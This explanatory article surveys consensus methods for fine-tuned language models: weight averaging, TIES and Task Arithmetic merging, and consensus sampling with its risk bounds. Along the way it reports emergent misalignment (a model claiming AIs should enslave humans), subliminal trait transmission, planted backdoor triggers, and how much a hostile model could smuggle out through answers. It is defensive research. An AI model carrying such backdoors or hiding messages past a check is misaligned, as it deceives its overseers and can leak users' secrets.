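# Keeping only what independently fine-tuned models share: consensus as a route to modular safety and capability control

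## What does it mean to keep only what several models share?

Consensus methods fine-tune several language models separately for the same purpose and keep only the behaviour the models share. Data that teach a model a useful skill can also teach it something unwanted, and reading the data often does not reveal this. Researchers propose consensus methods as a safeguard against this common problem.

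Suppose a company wants its assistant to end every answer with a joke and buys training examples from two vendors. Both vendors' answers end with jokes, but every answer from the first also opens with "Eagle:", and every answer from the second opens with "Topaz:". The company didn't ask for either opening and doesn't know to look for one. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) recreates this case in an experiment. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, answer a public set of instructions under two different sets of formatting rules, and kept 1,000 answers for each imaginary vendor. Anyone who opened the files would spot the two openings, which makes them easy to score. The procedure being tested receives only the two datasets, with no hint about which habit the buyer wanted. It has to rely on the joke appearing in both datasets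 and each opening appearing in only one.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the context *c*, the model computes a probability π(*v* | *c*) for every token *v* in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Pretraining, a long first round of training on a very large body of text, sets these weights.

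Fine-tuning is a further and much shorter round of training, usually on prompts *x* paired with example answers *y*. It adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable, which means reducing

−Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎),

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the answer and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Nothing in this sum refers to the purpose for which someone collected the examples. If every answer opens with "Eagle:", then making "Eagle:" more probable lowers the sum just as making the joke more probable does.

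The base model, π₀, is the model from which all the variants are fine-tuned. It may already be a polished assistant, though some papers use "base model" only for models that have had pretraining alone.

Many developers do not touch the original weights at all. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes them and trains a small add-on, the adapter. For a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted matrix is

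*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*,

where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *k*, the rank *r* is small, and α sets the size of the change. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold. This matters for consensus because it makes one fine-tuned model per vendor affordable, and because everything a vendor's data did to the model then sits in one separate adapter.

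### Why the data do not show what they teach

Cleaning the data before fine-tuning, the obvious remedy, works only if people know what to look for. Narang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names, and the model then showed nineteenth-century behaviour in unrelated conversations. The researchers had at first overlooked that the names were archaic.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a more worrying example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of the validation tasks. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans and gave harmful or illegal advice in response to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions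 unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

A security scanner would have flagged the code, but it would not have shown that training on it could lead a model to say humans should be enslaved. In control experiments, the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, and training on the same code did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the examples seem to display matters, not only the content of the answers. A filter that inspects answers one by one would treat the two datasets alike, even though their effects on the model differ.

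Adjusting the training does not seem to be an easy fix either. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every ten steps during fine-tuning and concluded that simple measures such as stopping early would not separate the task from the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well but scored better on broad alignment. They also describe the misalignment as broad yet uneven across evaluation questions, so a short test can miss it. If a dataset produces its side effect however a model is trained on it, a natural next step is to see whether a different dataset can help.

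### Traits that leave no visible trace

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that training data can transmit a trait even when, unlike insecure code, it looks entirely innocent. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding every output that broke the number format, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no comparable shift.

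Training on number sequences also transmitted misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and filtered out 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Neither manual inspection nor a language model acting as judge could reliably detect the trait in the filtered data. GPT-4.1 nano also did not pick up an animal preference when it only read, in its prompt, sequences written by a model with that preference.

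Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It requires the model that writes the data (the teacher) and the model trained on them (the student) to share a base model or have closely matched ones. Among the GPT models they tested, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, and those two reportedly started from the same weights. A theorem in the paper explains why the starting point matters. For imitation under squared error, suppose the teacher differs from the base by a small step *u* in its weights, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at the base model. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by roughly *Ju*. A student that starts at the base and takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*Ju*. The inner product of that direction with *u* is |*Ju*|², which is never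 negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs were about. If the student started elsewhere, its *J* would differ and the argument would fail. The argument also covers only a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

Consensus methods also start every variant from the same base model. Some finish by training a fresh copy of that model on answers the variants produced together. Hidden traits can pass to the new copy under these conditions.

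Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open-weight models. Its strength rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of answers about favourite animals before training. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, it appeared in 50.4% of answers when the test used that same prompt and 12.9% when the test left it out.

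The word "artifact" in the title is somewhat stronger than these experiments support. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is undisclosed, so Nief and colleagues could not check them. Adapters are also common in commercial fine-tuning services, so a flaw specific to adapters still matters in practice. The dependence on the prompt makes transmission less reliable, but it also means that a tester who uses the wrong system prompt may not detect it.

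### When someone plants the flaw

All of this can happen by accident. In poisoning, someone deliberately inserts examples to install a behaviour. The hardest such behaviour to notice is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data in which they had planted documents. Each planted document had a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and with as few as 250 planted documents the trigger raised perplexity by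 more than 200 in every model size. Standard evaluations can miss such a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.

Anthropic, the AI developer that took part in the study, cautions that these backdoors were simple and had low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They note that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of tampering with web data.

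### The premise and the support margin

Narang and colleagues start from how people make datasets. Every vendor builds its dataset to teach the skill the buyer ordered. Anything else a learner picks up from the data comes from an incidental choice or one party's bad intent. If the vendors are separate, the skill should recur across datasets while the unwanted effects differ. A learner could then tell them apart by counting how many datasets teach each one, without knowing the unwanted effects in advance.

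A source is one supplier's dataset. The benefit *b* is the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to teach, and a cost *c* is an unwanted behaviour that came with it. A source teaches a behaviour if fine-tuning the base model on that source alone makes the behaviour more frequent than in the base model on a fixed set of test prompts. The support of a behaviour is the number of sources that teach it. *S*_b is the set of sources that teach the benefit, and *S*_c is the set that teach a given cost.

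Narang and colleagues then make two assumptions. The learner knows which examples came from which source, as a company does when it buys from vendors under contract. And the benefit has more support than any single cost:

|*S*_b| > max_c |*S*_c|.

This inequality is the support margin. In the joke example, the benefit has a support of two and each opening has a support of one, so the inequality holds. With four sources, a skill that three teach has a margin over a flaw that two share. If a third source also has the flaw, there is no margin.

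The assumption does not require any source to be clean. All four vendors can deliver flawed data, and a hostile one can corrupt every example it supplies, as long as the flaws differ enough. The comparison is with the most widespread flaw, regardless of how many flaws there are in total.

The learner also cannot check this assumption. Working out *S*_c requires testing for a cost, and nobody knows which costs to test for. The learner instead has to judge from the data's provenance: who made it, with what tools, and from what material. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments do not establish that independently collected datasets reliably differ in the required way. The definition of a cost also counts only increases over the base model, so it leaves out bad habits that the base model already had.

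Knowing which source each example came from matters because each source needs its own model before the models can be compared. In the pooled joke data, half of the examples contain "Eagle:" and the other half contain "Topaz:", so the training objective would reward a single model for learning both. With separate models, agreement can be sought in three places. Weight merging uses the parameters, averaging or otherwise combining them into one model before any text is generated. Whole-answer methods use the models to evaluate complete answers and return one only if enough of the models would plausibly have generated it, abstaining otherwise. Token-level methods compare the models' next-token probabilities at every step and allow only continuations with enough support.

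In all three places, as Narang and colleagues put it, "agreement measures support, not correctness". Two vendors who copy from the same faulty textbook will produce models that share its errors. One company trading under two names can give its own errors a support of two. Different flaws in the data can also lead to the same flaw in the models. Betley and colleagues list bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code among the datasets that have each produced broad misalignment. Low support doesn't mean a behaviour is bad, either. A valuable skill that only one vendor taught has a support of one, the same as "Eagle:", so a rule based on agreement alone will treat the two alike.

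## What survives when the weights of fine-tuned models are averaged?

Weight merging needs fewer resources than any other way to look for agreement. It requires no further training and no access to the suppliers' data, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than the base model. But plain averaging doesn't check whether the models agree, so any filtering it does is a side effect of the arithmetic.

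### Shared and private changes

Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θᵢ the weights after fine-tuning on source *i*. Suppose the change between them has two parts: *s*, which every source produces, and *p*ᵢ, which only source *i* produces. Then

θᵢ = θ₀ + *s* + *p*ᵢ,

and the average of *m* such models is

θ₀ + *s* + (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ)/*m*.

Averaging *m* models leaves the shared part *s* unchanged, because adding *m* copies of *s* and dividing by *m* gives *s*. The part private to each model shrinks to 1/*m* of its size.

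Suppose four vendors' models have private components that each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as random directions in a space with millions of dimensions very nearly are. The average contains a quarter of each private component, and by Pythagoras these quarters together have length √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. The merged model is therefore half as far from the ideal θ₀ + *s* as any single model, but only a quarter as far in any one vendor's private direction as that vendor's own model.

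A behaviour that *k* of the *m* sources share keeps *k*/*m* of its strength. With four sources, a skill that three teach survives at 3/4 and a flaw that two share survives at 1/2. The support margin therefore leaves the skill stronger than the flaw, but averaging has no cutoff below which a behaviour disappears. Multiplying the averaged weight change by a constant doesn't help, because it scales the skill and the flaw equally.

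With LoRA adapters, the products *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ should be averaged, because averaging the *B* and *A* matrices separately and then multiplying them produces terms such as *B*₁*A*₂, which are not part of any source model's update.

The split into *s* and *p*ᵢ is an assumption, and nobody can identify the two parts by inspecting the weights. There is some evidence, though, that an unwanted behaviour can have its own direction in weight space. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in CLIP, a model that links images with text. They then fine-tuned each backdoored model further on 2,000 images containing the trigger and subtracted the resulting change in weights, which served as an estimate of the backdoor's direction. This removed about 98% or more of the attack's success in every test and kept roughly 96% of the accuracy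 on clean images. Subtraction can remove a private part completely, while averaging only shrinks it. However, subtraction required knowing the trigger in these tests, which averaging does not.

### Why a smaller change can leave the behaviour in place

A model's behaviour does not shrink in proportion to the change in its weights. Suppose a model either opens an answer with "Eagle:" or doesn't, and let *g* be its score for the first option minus its score for the second. The probability of "Eagle:" is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If *g* is −6 in the base model, the probability is 0.25%. If fine-tuning raises *g* by 12, to +6, the probability rises to 99.75%. Keeping only a quarter of the weight change would then give *g* = −3 and a probability of about 5%, if *g* moves in proportion to the weights (a rough approximation).

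Now suppose longer training had raised *g* by 30 instead. The fine-tuned model would then produce "Eagle:" practically 100% of the time instead of 99.75%, a difference that testing the two models separately would hardly reveal. But a quarter of the increase in *g* gives *g* = +1.5 and a probability of 82%, so averaging leaves the habit largely intact, whereas it nearly removed the habit from the first model.

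### Shortcuts, bias and memorised text

*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) directly tested whether averaging keeps what models share and loses the rest. The researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In part of the training data, they inserted special tokens that determined the label by a simple rule. One rule based the label on which of two tokens appeared, and another on the order of the two tokens. Each model learned the task along with one such shortcut.

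When the researchers averaged six of these models, accuracy on examples that only a shortcut could solve fell to around chance. On ordinary reviews, the average was slightly but significantly more accurate than the individual models. A single model trained on all the data together kept most of the shortcuts. The arithmetic predicts that averaging will remove shortcuts the models don't share and keep those they do. Another experiment tested the second part by averaging two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of their own. The average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and tended to lose the other two, so averaging preserves shared flaws as well as shared skills.

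In one pair of models, the first had learned that a certain token determines the label, and the second had learned that the token counts only when another, "context" token is also present. Both scored perfectly on reviews containing both tokens, but accuracy on those reviews dropped when the weights were set partway between the two models'. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the models were using different underlying skills. This is a problem for the whole approach, because two vendors can teach the same wanted behaviour and averaging can still damage it if their models produce that behaviour in different ways.

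The results on social bias are less clear-cut. The researchers trained one classifier on tweets in which 80% of the positive examples came from men, and another in which 80% came from young authors, with the proportions reversed for negative examples. They measured bias as the difference in the classifier's predictions between the two groups. Merging cut the age gap from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender gap from 0.122 to 0.047, and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. A single model trained on the pooled data had a larger age gap (0.099) but a smaller gender gap (0.033), and was about two points more accurate than either merged model.

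Pooling worked here because each dataset was balanced on the attribute that was skewed in the other. If the two are equal in size, the 80% becomes 65% in the combined data. No other dataset offset the inserted shortcuts in this way. Zaman and colleagues also chose the mixing proportions by looking at the bias they wanted to reduce, which requires knowing what flaw to look for.

To test memorisation, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a small text generator, on news articles. A third of each model's training set was common to all three. They measured memorisation with a likelihood ratio that compares a text's probability under the original GPT-2 with its probability under the fine-tuned model. A score of 1.00 means that fine-tuning made the text no more probable, which they take to mean no memorisation, and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each model scored 0.22 on its own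 training articles. The model made by averaging the three models' weights scored about 0.66 on articles that only one model was trained on and 0.24 on articles that all three were trained on.

When two, three and four models were averaged, the score on private articles was 0.485, 0.656 and 0.758. On a logarithmic scale, where a score of 1.00 means no memorisation remains, that leaves 47%, 28% and 18% of the original memorisation. Dividing the original memorisation by the number of models would give 50%, 33% and 25%. The measured values are surprisingly close to these for a nonlinear system like a language model.

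Part of the fall, however, comes from overfitting rather than forgetting. The individual models scored about 1.5 on articles they had not been trained on, which means fine-tuning had made unfamiliar news less probable. Mixing in such models raises the score even if nothing has been forgotten. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that merged models still show more memorization of private articles than of text that none of the individual models was trained on.

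The pooled model memorised the private articles more than the merged model did, with a score of 0.32. But it predicted new articles better, with a perplexity of 27.5 against 30.6 (lower is better). GPT-2 before any fine-tuning did better than both, at 23.5. So this experiment shows that averaging weakened unwanted memorisation, but not whether averaging preserves gains in prediction, because fine-tuning had produced none.

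BERT and GPT-2 are also old and very small by current standards, and the shortcut and bias tests involved choosing a label, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

### Merging away a backdoor

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested averaging against deliberate attacks. They trained BERT classifiers on film reviews, 20% of which were poisoned. In one attack, rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" in a review made the model call it negative. Attack success is the share of triggered reviews that the model labels as the attacker wants. For the rare-string trigger, attack success after averaging depended heavily on the other models in the average.

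| Models averaged with the backdoored one | Backdoored model's share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One clean model, same review dataset | 1/2 | 59.3% |
| One clean model, Amazon reviews | 1/2 | 78.0% |
| One clean model, Yelp reviews | 1/2 | 84.8% |
| One clean model, IMDB reviews | 1/2 | 99.5% |
| Three clean models: Amazon, Yelp and IMDB | 1/4 | 13.1% |
| Four models with other backdoors | 1/5 | 17.3% |
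| Four models with other backdoors and one clean model | 1/6 | 12.7% |
| Clean model alone, for comparison | 0 | 8.6% |

Halving the backdoored model's change was far from enough to disable the backdoor, and it had almost no effect when the partner was the IMDB model. Reducing the change to a quarter was enough. The row with no clean model is the most relevant to consensus, because most of the triggers failed on the merged model even though every source model was backdoored. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

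By contrast, the same halving largely suppressed a backdoor in a text generator. Arora and colleagues downloaded language models that produced a malicious string in response to a trigger phrase, and averaged them with a clean model. The string's frequency fell from 98.5% to 2%. On four standard benchmarks, the merged model scored between the clean model and the backdoored one, so it kept some of the damage the attack had done to ordinary abilities.

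Training time also mattered. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and its clean partner for only three, attack success after merging was 67.3%, well above the other combinations. This is consistent with longer training making the private part larger, and an attacker who anticipates merging could exploit this by training longer. But when Arora and colleagues merged six models with varied training times, the backdoors had little effect.

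When the six-model merge was repeated with adapters on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models from 2023, attack success for the rare strings fell to 7% and 5%. These models are much closer to current ones than BERT is, but the task was still classifying film reviews. The method requires all the models to have the same architecture and task.

### When merging keeps the backdoor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, mostly confirm that merging works against backdoors. They fine-tuned a second model on a small amount of clean data and merged it with the backdoored one. This cut the success rate of one attack on the first LLaMA model from 99.7% to 8.4% on a task of recognising emotions in text.

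A side experiment on the same task had the opposite result. Merging a model fine-tuned on clean data with one fine-tuned on backdoor data produced a model that was 92% accurate on clean text and whose backdoor worked 83% of the time.

The backdoored model is a more likely explanation for the difference than the clean partner, which had ten times as much clean data as the partner in the successful merge and so should have helped. In the successful merge, the backdoored model had learned the ordinary task from the full clean dataset and the backdoor from a smaller set of poisoned examples. In the failed merge, it had mainly learned the backdoor, so the part it didn't share with its partner was probably larger. Consensus also assumes that the models have a common purpose, and these two did not. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as ordinary merging, in which the combined model inherits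 the abilities of both models.

They then swapped the roles of clean and backdoor data and repeated the method. The merged model followed the trigger every time and scored 0% on clean text. Merging had removed the useful ability because this was now the one that the models did not share.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived merging in a more realistic setting (*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*). They merged six image classifiers built on CLIP, each for a different task, such as reading digits or recognising land use in satellite photographs. Two of the six had backdoors. Even with the best existing merging method, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on those two models' tasks. It also became more effective on a task whose own model had no backdoor.

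Much of this contrast comes from the purpose of the merge. Arora and colleagues' models all classified sentiment, so every model had the useful skill, while each backdoor was in only one. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each useful skill was also in only one model. A merging method that keeps six separate skills has to preserve changes found in a single model, and a backdoor is one of those changes. Results from merging models with different skills are therefore weak evidence about consensus, even though the software and often the formulas are the same.

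### Voting on each weight

Some merging rules work more like a vote. TIES merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from each model's change relative to the base and keeps only the largest changes, often the top 20%. For each weight, it then adds the remaining changes across models, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes with that sign.

TIES chooses the direction of each weight's change by the total size of the changes in each direction, not by how many models agree. Suppose three models raise a weight by 0.02, a fourth lowers it by 0.10, and all four changes survive the trimming. The changes sum to −0.04, so TIES drops the three positive changes and keeps −0.10 in full. Plain averaging would have given −0.01. If only one of the four models made a large change to a weight, TIES averages over that model alone and keeps the change whole, whereas plain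 averaging would have cut it to a quarter.

This makes sense for TIES's original purpose of stopping models with different skills from interfering with one another, but it seems counterproductive for consensus. In practice the difference was small when the models were fine-tuned on the same review dataset. Arora and colleagues report average attack success of 22.8% with TIES and 23.1% with plain averaging. TIES did worse when the clean models were fine-tuned on other datasets.

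A rule closer to consensus would keep a change only if every model moved the weight in the same direction. NegMerge, a method for removing capabilities, uses this kind of sign agreement. With few models, however, signs often agree by chance. If four models each move a weight up or down at random, all four agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With two models, the probability is one in two. A sign filter would therefore keep a fair amount of change specific to individual models. It also tests each weight separately, whereas a behaviour usually depends on many weights together.

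### Counting the shared part too often

Many merging methods add the models' changes instead of averaging them. Adding *m* changes multiplies the shared part, *s*, by *m* and keeps every private part at full size, so the shared part can end up far too strong. Task Arithmetic, a widely used method, multiplies the sum by a fixed factor, which Yang and colleagues give as 0.3. With eight models, a fully shared part ends up at 2.4 times its proper strength, and each private part at 0.3 times its original size.

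Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, show that this over-counting damages merged models. They break the summed change in each layer into separate directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. For each direction, let *a*ᵢ be the contribution of model *i*'s change. They then calculate how strongly the sum exaggerates that contribution:

1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨*a*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ⟩ / ‖*a*ᵢ‖².

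The inner product ⟨*a*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ⟩ is positive when the contributions of models *i* and *j* point in broadly the same direction. If all eight models make the same contribution, the value is 8. If their contributions are at right angles, the value is 1 and there is no exaggeration. The correction roughly divides the strength of each direction by the average of these values across the models.

The correction raised Task Arithmetic's average accuracy on eight image-classification tasks from 68.9% to 81.9%. With Llama2-7B, it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46.1% to 52.2%. These tests measured only useful skills, so they don't show how the correction affects unwanted behaviours.

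The formula still gives a strong hint. The correction averages the contributions that are the same in every model, which restores *s* to its proper size, and leaves the sum unchanged where contributions are at right angles. In the ideal case, the result is *s* plus every private part at full strength. That is what someone combining eight different skills wants, but the company that bought jokes from two vendors would get a model with the joke at normal strength and the pushes towards "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" both undiluted.

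## What can be guaranteed when models must agree on a whole answer?

Weight merging doesn't compare what the original models would write, so it provides no guarantee about the merged model's answers. Rules that keep the models separate can provide one. A language model can compute the probability of any complete answer, including one that another model wrote, by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Whole-answer methods compare these probabilities across the models.

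### A rule against copying

The idea comes from copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, the owner of a work has to show that the copier had access to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with one that never saw the work. They call a model *p* near access-free to within β bits if, for every copyrighted work *C* and every output *y*,

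*p*(*y*) ≤ 2ᵝ × safe_C(*y*),

where safe_C is a model whose training data did not include *C*. If safe_C would produce the work only by a freak accident, *p* can be at most 2ᵝ times as likely to produce it.

To build such a model, a developer splits the training data into two parts so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them. The developer trains a model on each part, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and then samples from

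*p*(*y*) = min(*q*₁(*y*), *q*₂(*y*)) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ_y min(*q*₁(*y*), *q*₂(*y*)).

*Z* is the overlap of the two models, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The minimum of *q*₁(*y*) and *q*₂(*y*) is never larger than either, so *p*(*y*) is at most *q*₁(*y*)/*Z* and at most *q*₂(*y*)/*Z*. One of the two models was not trained on the work, so the combined model is at most 1/*Z* times as likely to reproduce it as that model, which could do so only by chance.

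Suppose each of two models outputs a different memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both learned. Each text has probability 1/2 under one model and practically zero under the other, so taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output removes both texts and leaves only the shared distribution, with an overlap of 1/2. If a work may appear in up to *m* places in the data, the developer needs to split the data into *m* + 1 parts so that at least one part lacks the work.

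Vyas and colleagues tried a variant of the rule on a small image generator. They added copies of two pictures to its training images until the two made up about 2% of the set, and the generator reproduced both. They then trained two more generators on halves of the data, with one of the pictures in each half. The variant rejected an output if the original generator gave it more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that at least one of the other two did. It rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the rest copied either picture. Even a factor as large as 2⁵⁰⁰ can protect against copying, because they estimate the probability of producing one particular picture by chance at roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

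The definition limits copying in response to a single prompt that does not depend on the training data. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying, because the guarantee does not cover a user who sends many prompts, or one prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

### Consensus sampling, one draw at a time

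In the copyright setting, nobody is trying to sabotage the models. If one model may be hostile, taking the minimum gives it a veto, because it can reduce the overlap to zero by giving every sensible answer a probability of zero. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the minimum with an average of the smallest few probabilities. The paper addresses flaws that no inspection of the output can reveal, such as a message hidden in ordinary text (steganography) or a security hole disguised as normal code.

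Suppose two models independently give the same answer to a prompt, word for word. Returning that answer is reasonable even if one of the models is malicious, because the other one wrote it too. Long answers almost never match exactly, but comparing the probabilities that the models assign to an answer serves the same purpose without requiring a match.

The user has *k* models and sets two numbers: *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and *R*, the maximum number of tries. The procedure has four steps:

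1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write a complete answer *y*.
2. Compute the probability of *y* under all *k* models.
3. Let low(*y*) be the mean of the *s* smallest of these probabilities and all(*y*) the mean of all *k*. Return *y* with probability low(*y*)/all(*y*).
4. Otherwise discard *y* and start again. After *R* failures, abstain.

With *s* = 1, low(*y*) is simply the smallest probability, so the procedure samples from the same distribution as the copyright rule.

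Now suppose there are three models, *s* = 2, and the prompt has only three possible answers. Answers A and B are fine, and C has a hidden flaw. Model 3 is bad, but the procedure has no information about which model is bad or which answer is flawed.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | low(*y*) | all(*y*) | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.317 | 55% |
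| B | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.377 | 58% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.307 | 3% |

Suppose the first draw picks model 3, which writes C. The two smallest probabilities of C are both 0.01, so low(C) is 0.01. Dividing by 0.307 gives a 3% chance of acceptance, so the procedure will almost certainly discard C and try again. If the second draw picks model 1 and it writes A, the chance of acceptance is 55%.

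The probability that a single try both draws *y* and accepts it is all(*y*) × low(*y*)/all(*y*), which equals low(*y*). The low(*y*) column adds up to 0.405, the chance that a try succeeds. Kalai and colleagues call this sum *Z*, as in the copyright rule. Five tries all fail with probability 0.595⁵, or 7.5%. When the procedure answers, it returns C with probability 0.01/0.405, or 2.5%. Returning the output of a randomly chosen model would have produced C 31% of the time.

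The result depends on choosing *s* correctly. If model 2 had the same probabilities as model 3, low(C) would rise to 0.455 and C would make up 82% of the answers. Only one model would then be safe, so *s* = 2 would be too high. That mistake is easy to make when nobody knows how many models are safe.

### Why the risk stays within a fixed multiple

Let *U* be any set of unsafe answers. A model's risk is the probability that its answer falls in *U*. Let ε be the average risk of the *s* safest models. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues is that consensus sampling returns an answer in *U* with probability at most *R*ε.

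The proof starts with a single try, which returns *y* with probability low(*y*). *R* tries therefore return *y* with probability at most *R* × low(*y*), and adding this up over every answer in *U* gives a risk of at most *R* times the sum of low(*y*) over *U*. Because low(*y*) is the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models give to *y*, it is at most the mean over the *s* safest models. So the sum of low(*y*) over *U* is at most the average probability that the *s* safest models give to *U*, which is ε. The risk is therefore at most *R* × ε.

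An early version of the paper compared the models rank by rank in the last step, and that argument can fail. Suppose one model gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.1. Taking the larger probability for each answer gives a total of 0.2, although neither model has a risk above 0.1. Comparing averages instead avoids the problem, and the theorem holds.

The proof does not depend on what is in *U*, so the theorem covers even flaws that nobody has thought of. It also assumes nothing about the other *k* − *s* models, which can be hostile and can coordinate. Kalai and colleagues do assume that the reported probabilities are genuine, which is a mild assumption for a company that holds the weights of all its fine-tuned models.

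However, the limit is only useful if ε is far smaller than 1/*R*. A safe model has about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular 100-bit hidden message by accident, and multiplying that by 50 makes no practical difference. But if the safe models write insecure code 1% of the time, 50 tries give a limit of 50%, which is nearly useless. Likewise, if models without the first vendor's data still open 0.25% of their answers with "Eagle:", the limit for that opening is 12.5%. The theorem therefore protects strongly against outputs a normal model would almost never write, but much less against ordinary faults and habits.

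The actual risk can be well below the limit. The exact chance of returning *y* is low(*y*) × (1 − (1 − *Z*)ᴿ)/*Z*, so the risk is also at most ε/*Z*, however large *R* is. In the worked example, with ε at 1% and five tries, the limit is 5% and the actual risk is 2.3%.

These guarantees apply to one answer at a time, and the risk accumulates with use, so a thousand answers could carry a thousand times the risk of one. Kalai and colleagues also point out that some harms, such as treating one group of users worse than another on average, don't belong to any single answer, so no set *U* describes them.

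### How much a hostile model can smuggle out

A hostile model might use the answers to send a message, such as a stolen password. Kalai and colleagues show that each answer can carry at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits from the untrusted models, beyond what the safe models' answers already reveal.

The reason is easier to see if the procedure runs in a different order. It first draws *R* answers from the safe models alone, picking one of these models at random each time. It then goes through the answers in order and accepts *y* with probability low(*y*) divided by the safe models' mean probability for *y*. This ratio is never above 1, because low(*y*) is the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities. Each try still returns *y* with probability low(*y*), so the results have the same distribution as in consensus sampling. But the untrusted models now generate none of the answers and affect only which of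 the *R* answers is returned, or whether none is. There are *R* + 1 possible outcomes, so log₂(*R* + 1) bits are enough to record the untrusted models' influence.

With 50 tries the limit is 5.7 bits per answer, slightly more than it takes to specify one letter of the alphabet. These bits also add up, so a hostile model that reached the limit every time could send a 128-bit encryption key in 23 answers.

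### Whether another rule could do better

Kalai and colleagues judge a rule by how often it abstains and by its worst-case factor, which is the largest possible ratio of the rule's risk to the average risk of any *s* models. No rule beats consensus sampling on one of these measures without doing worse on the other.

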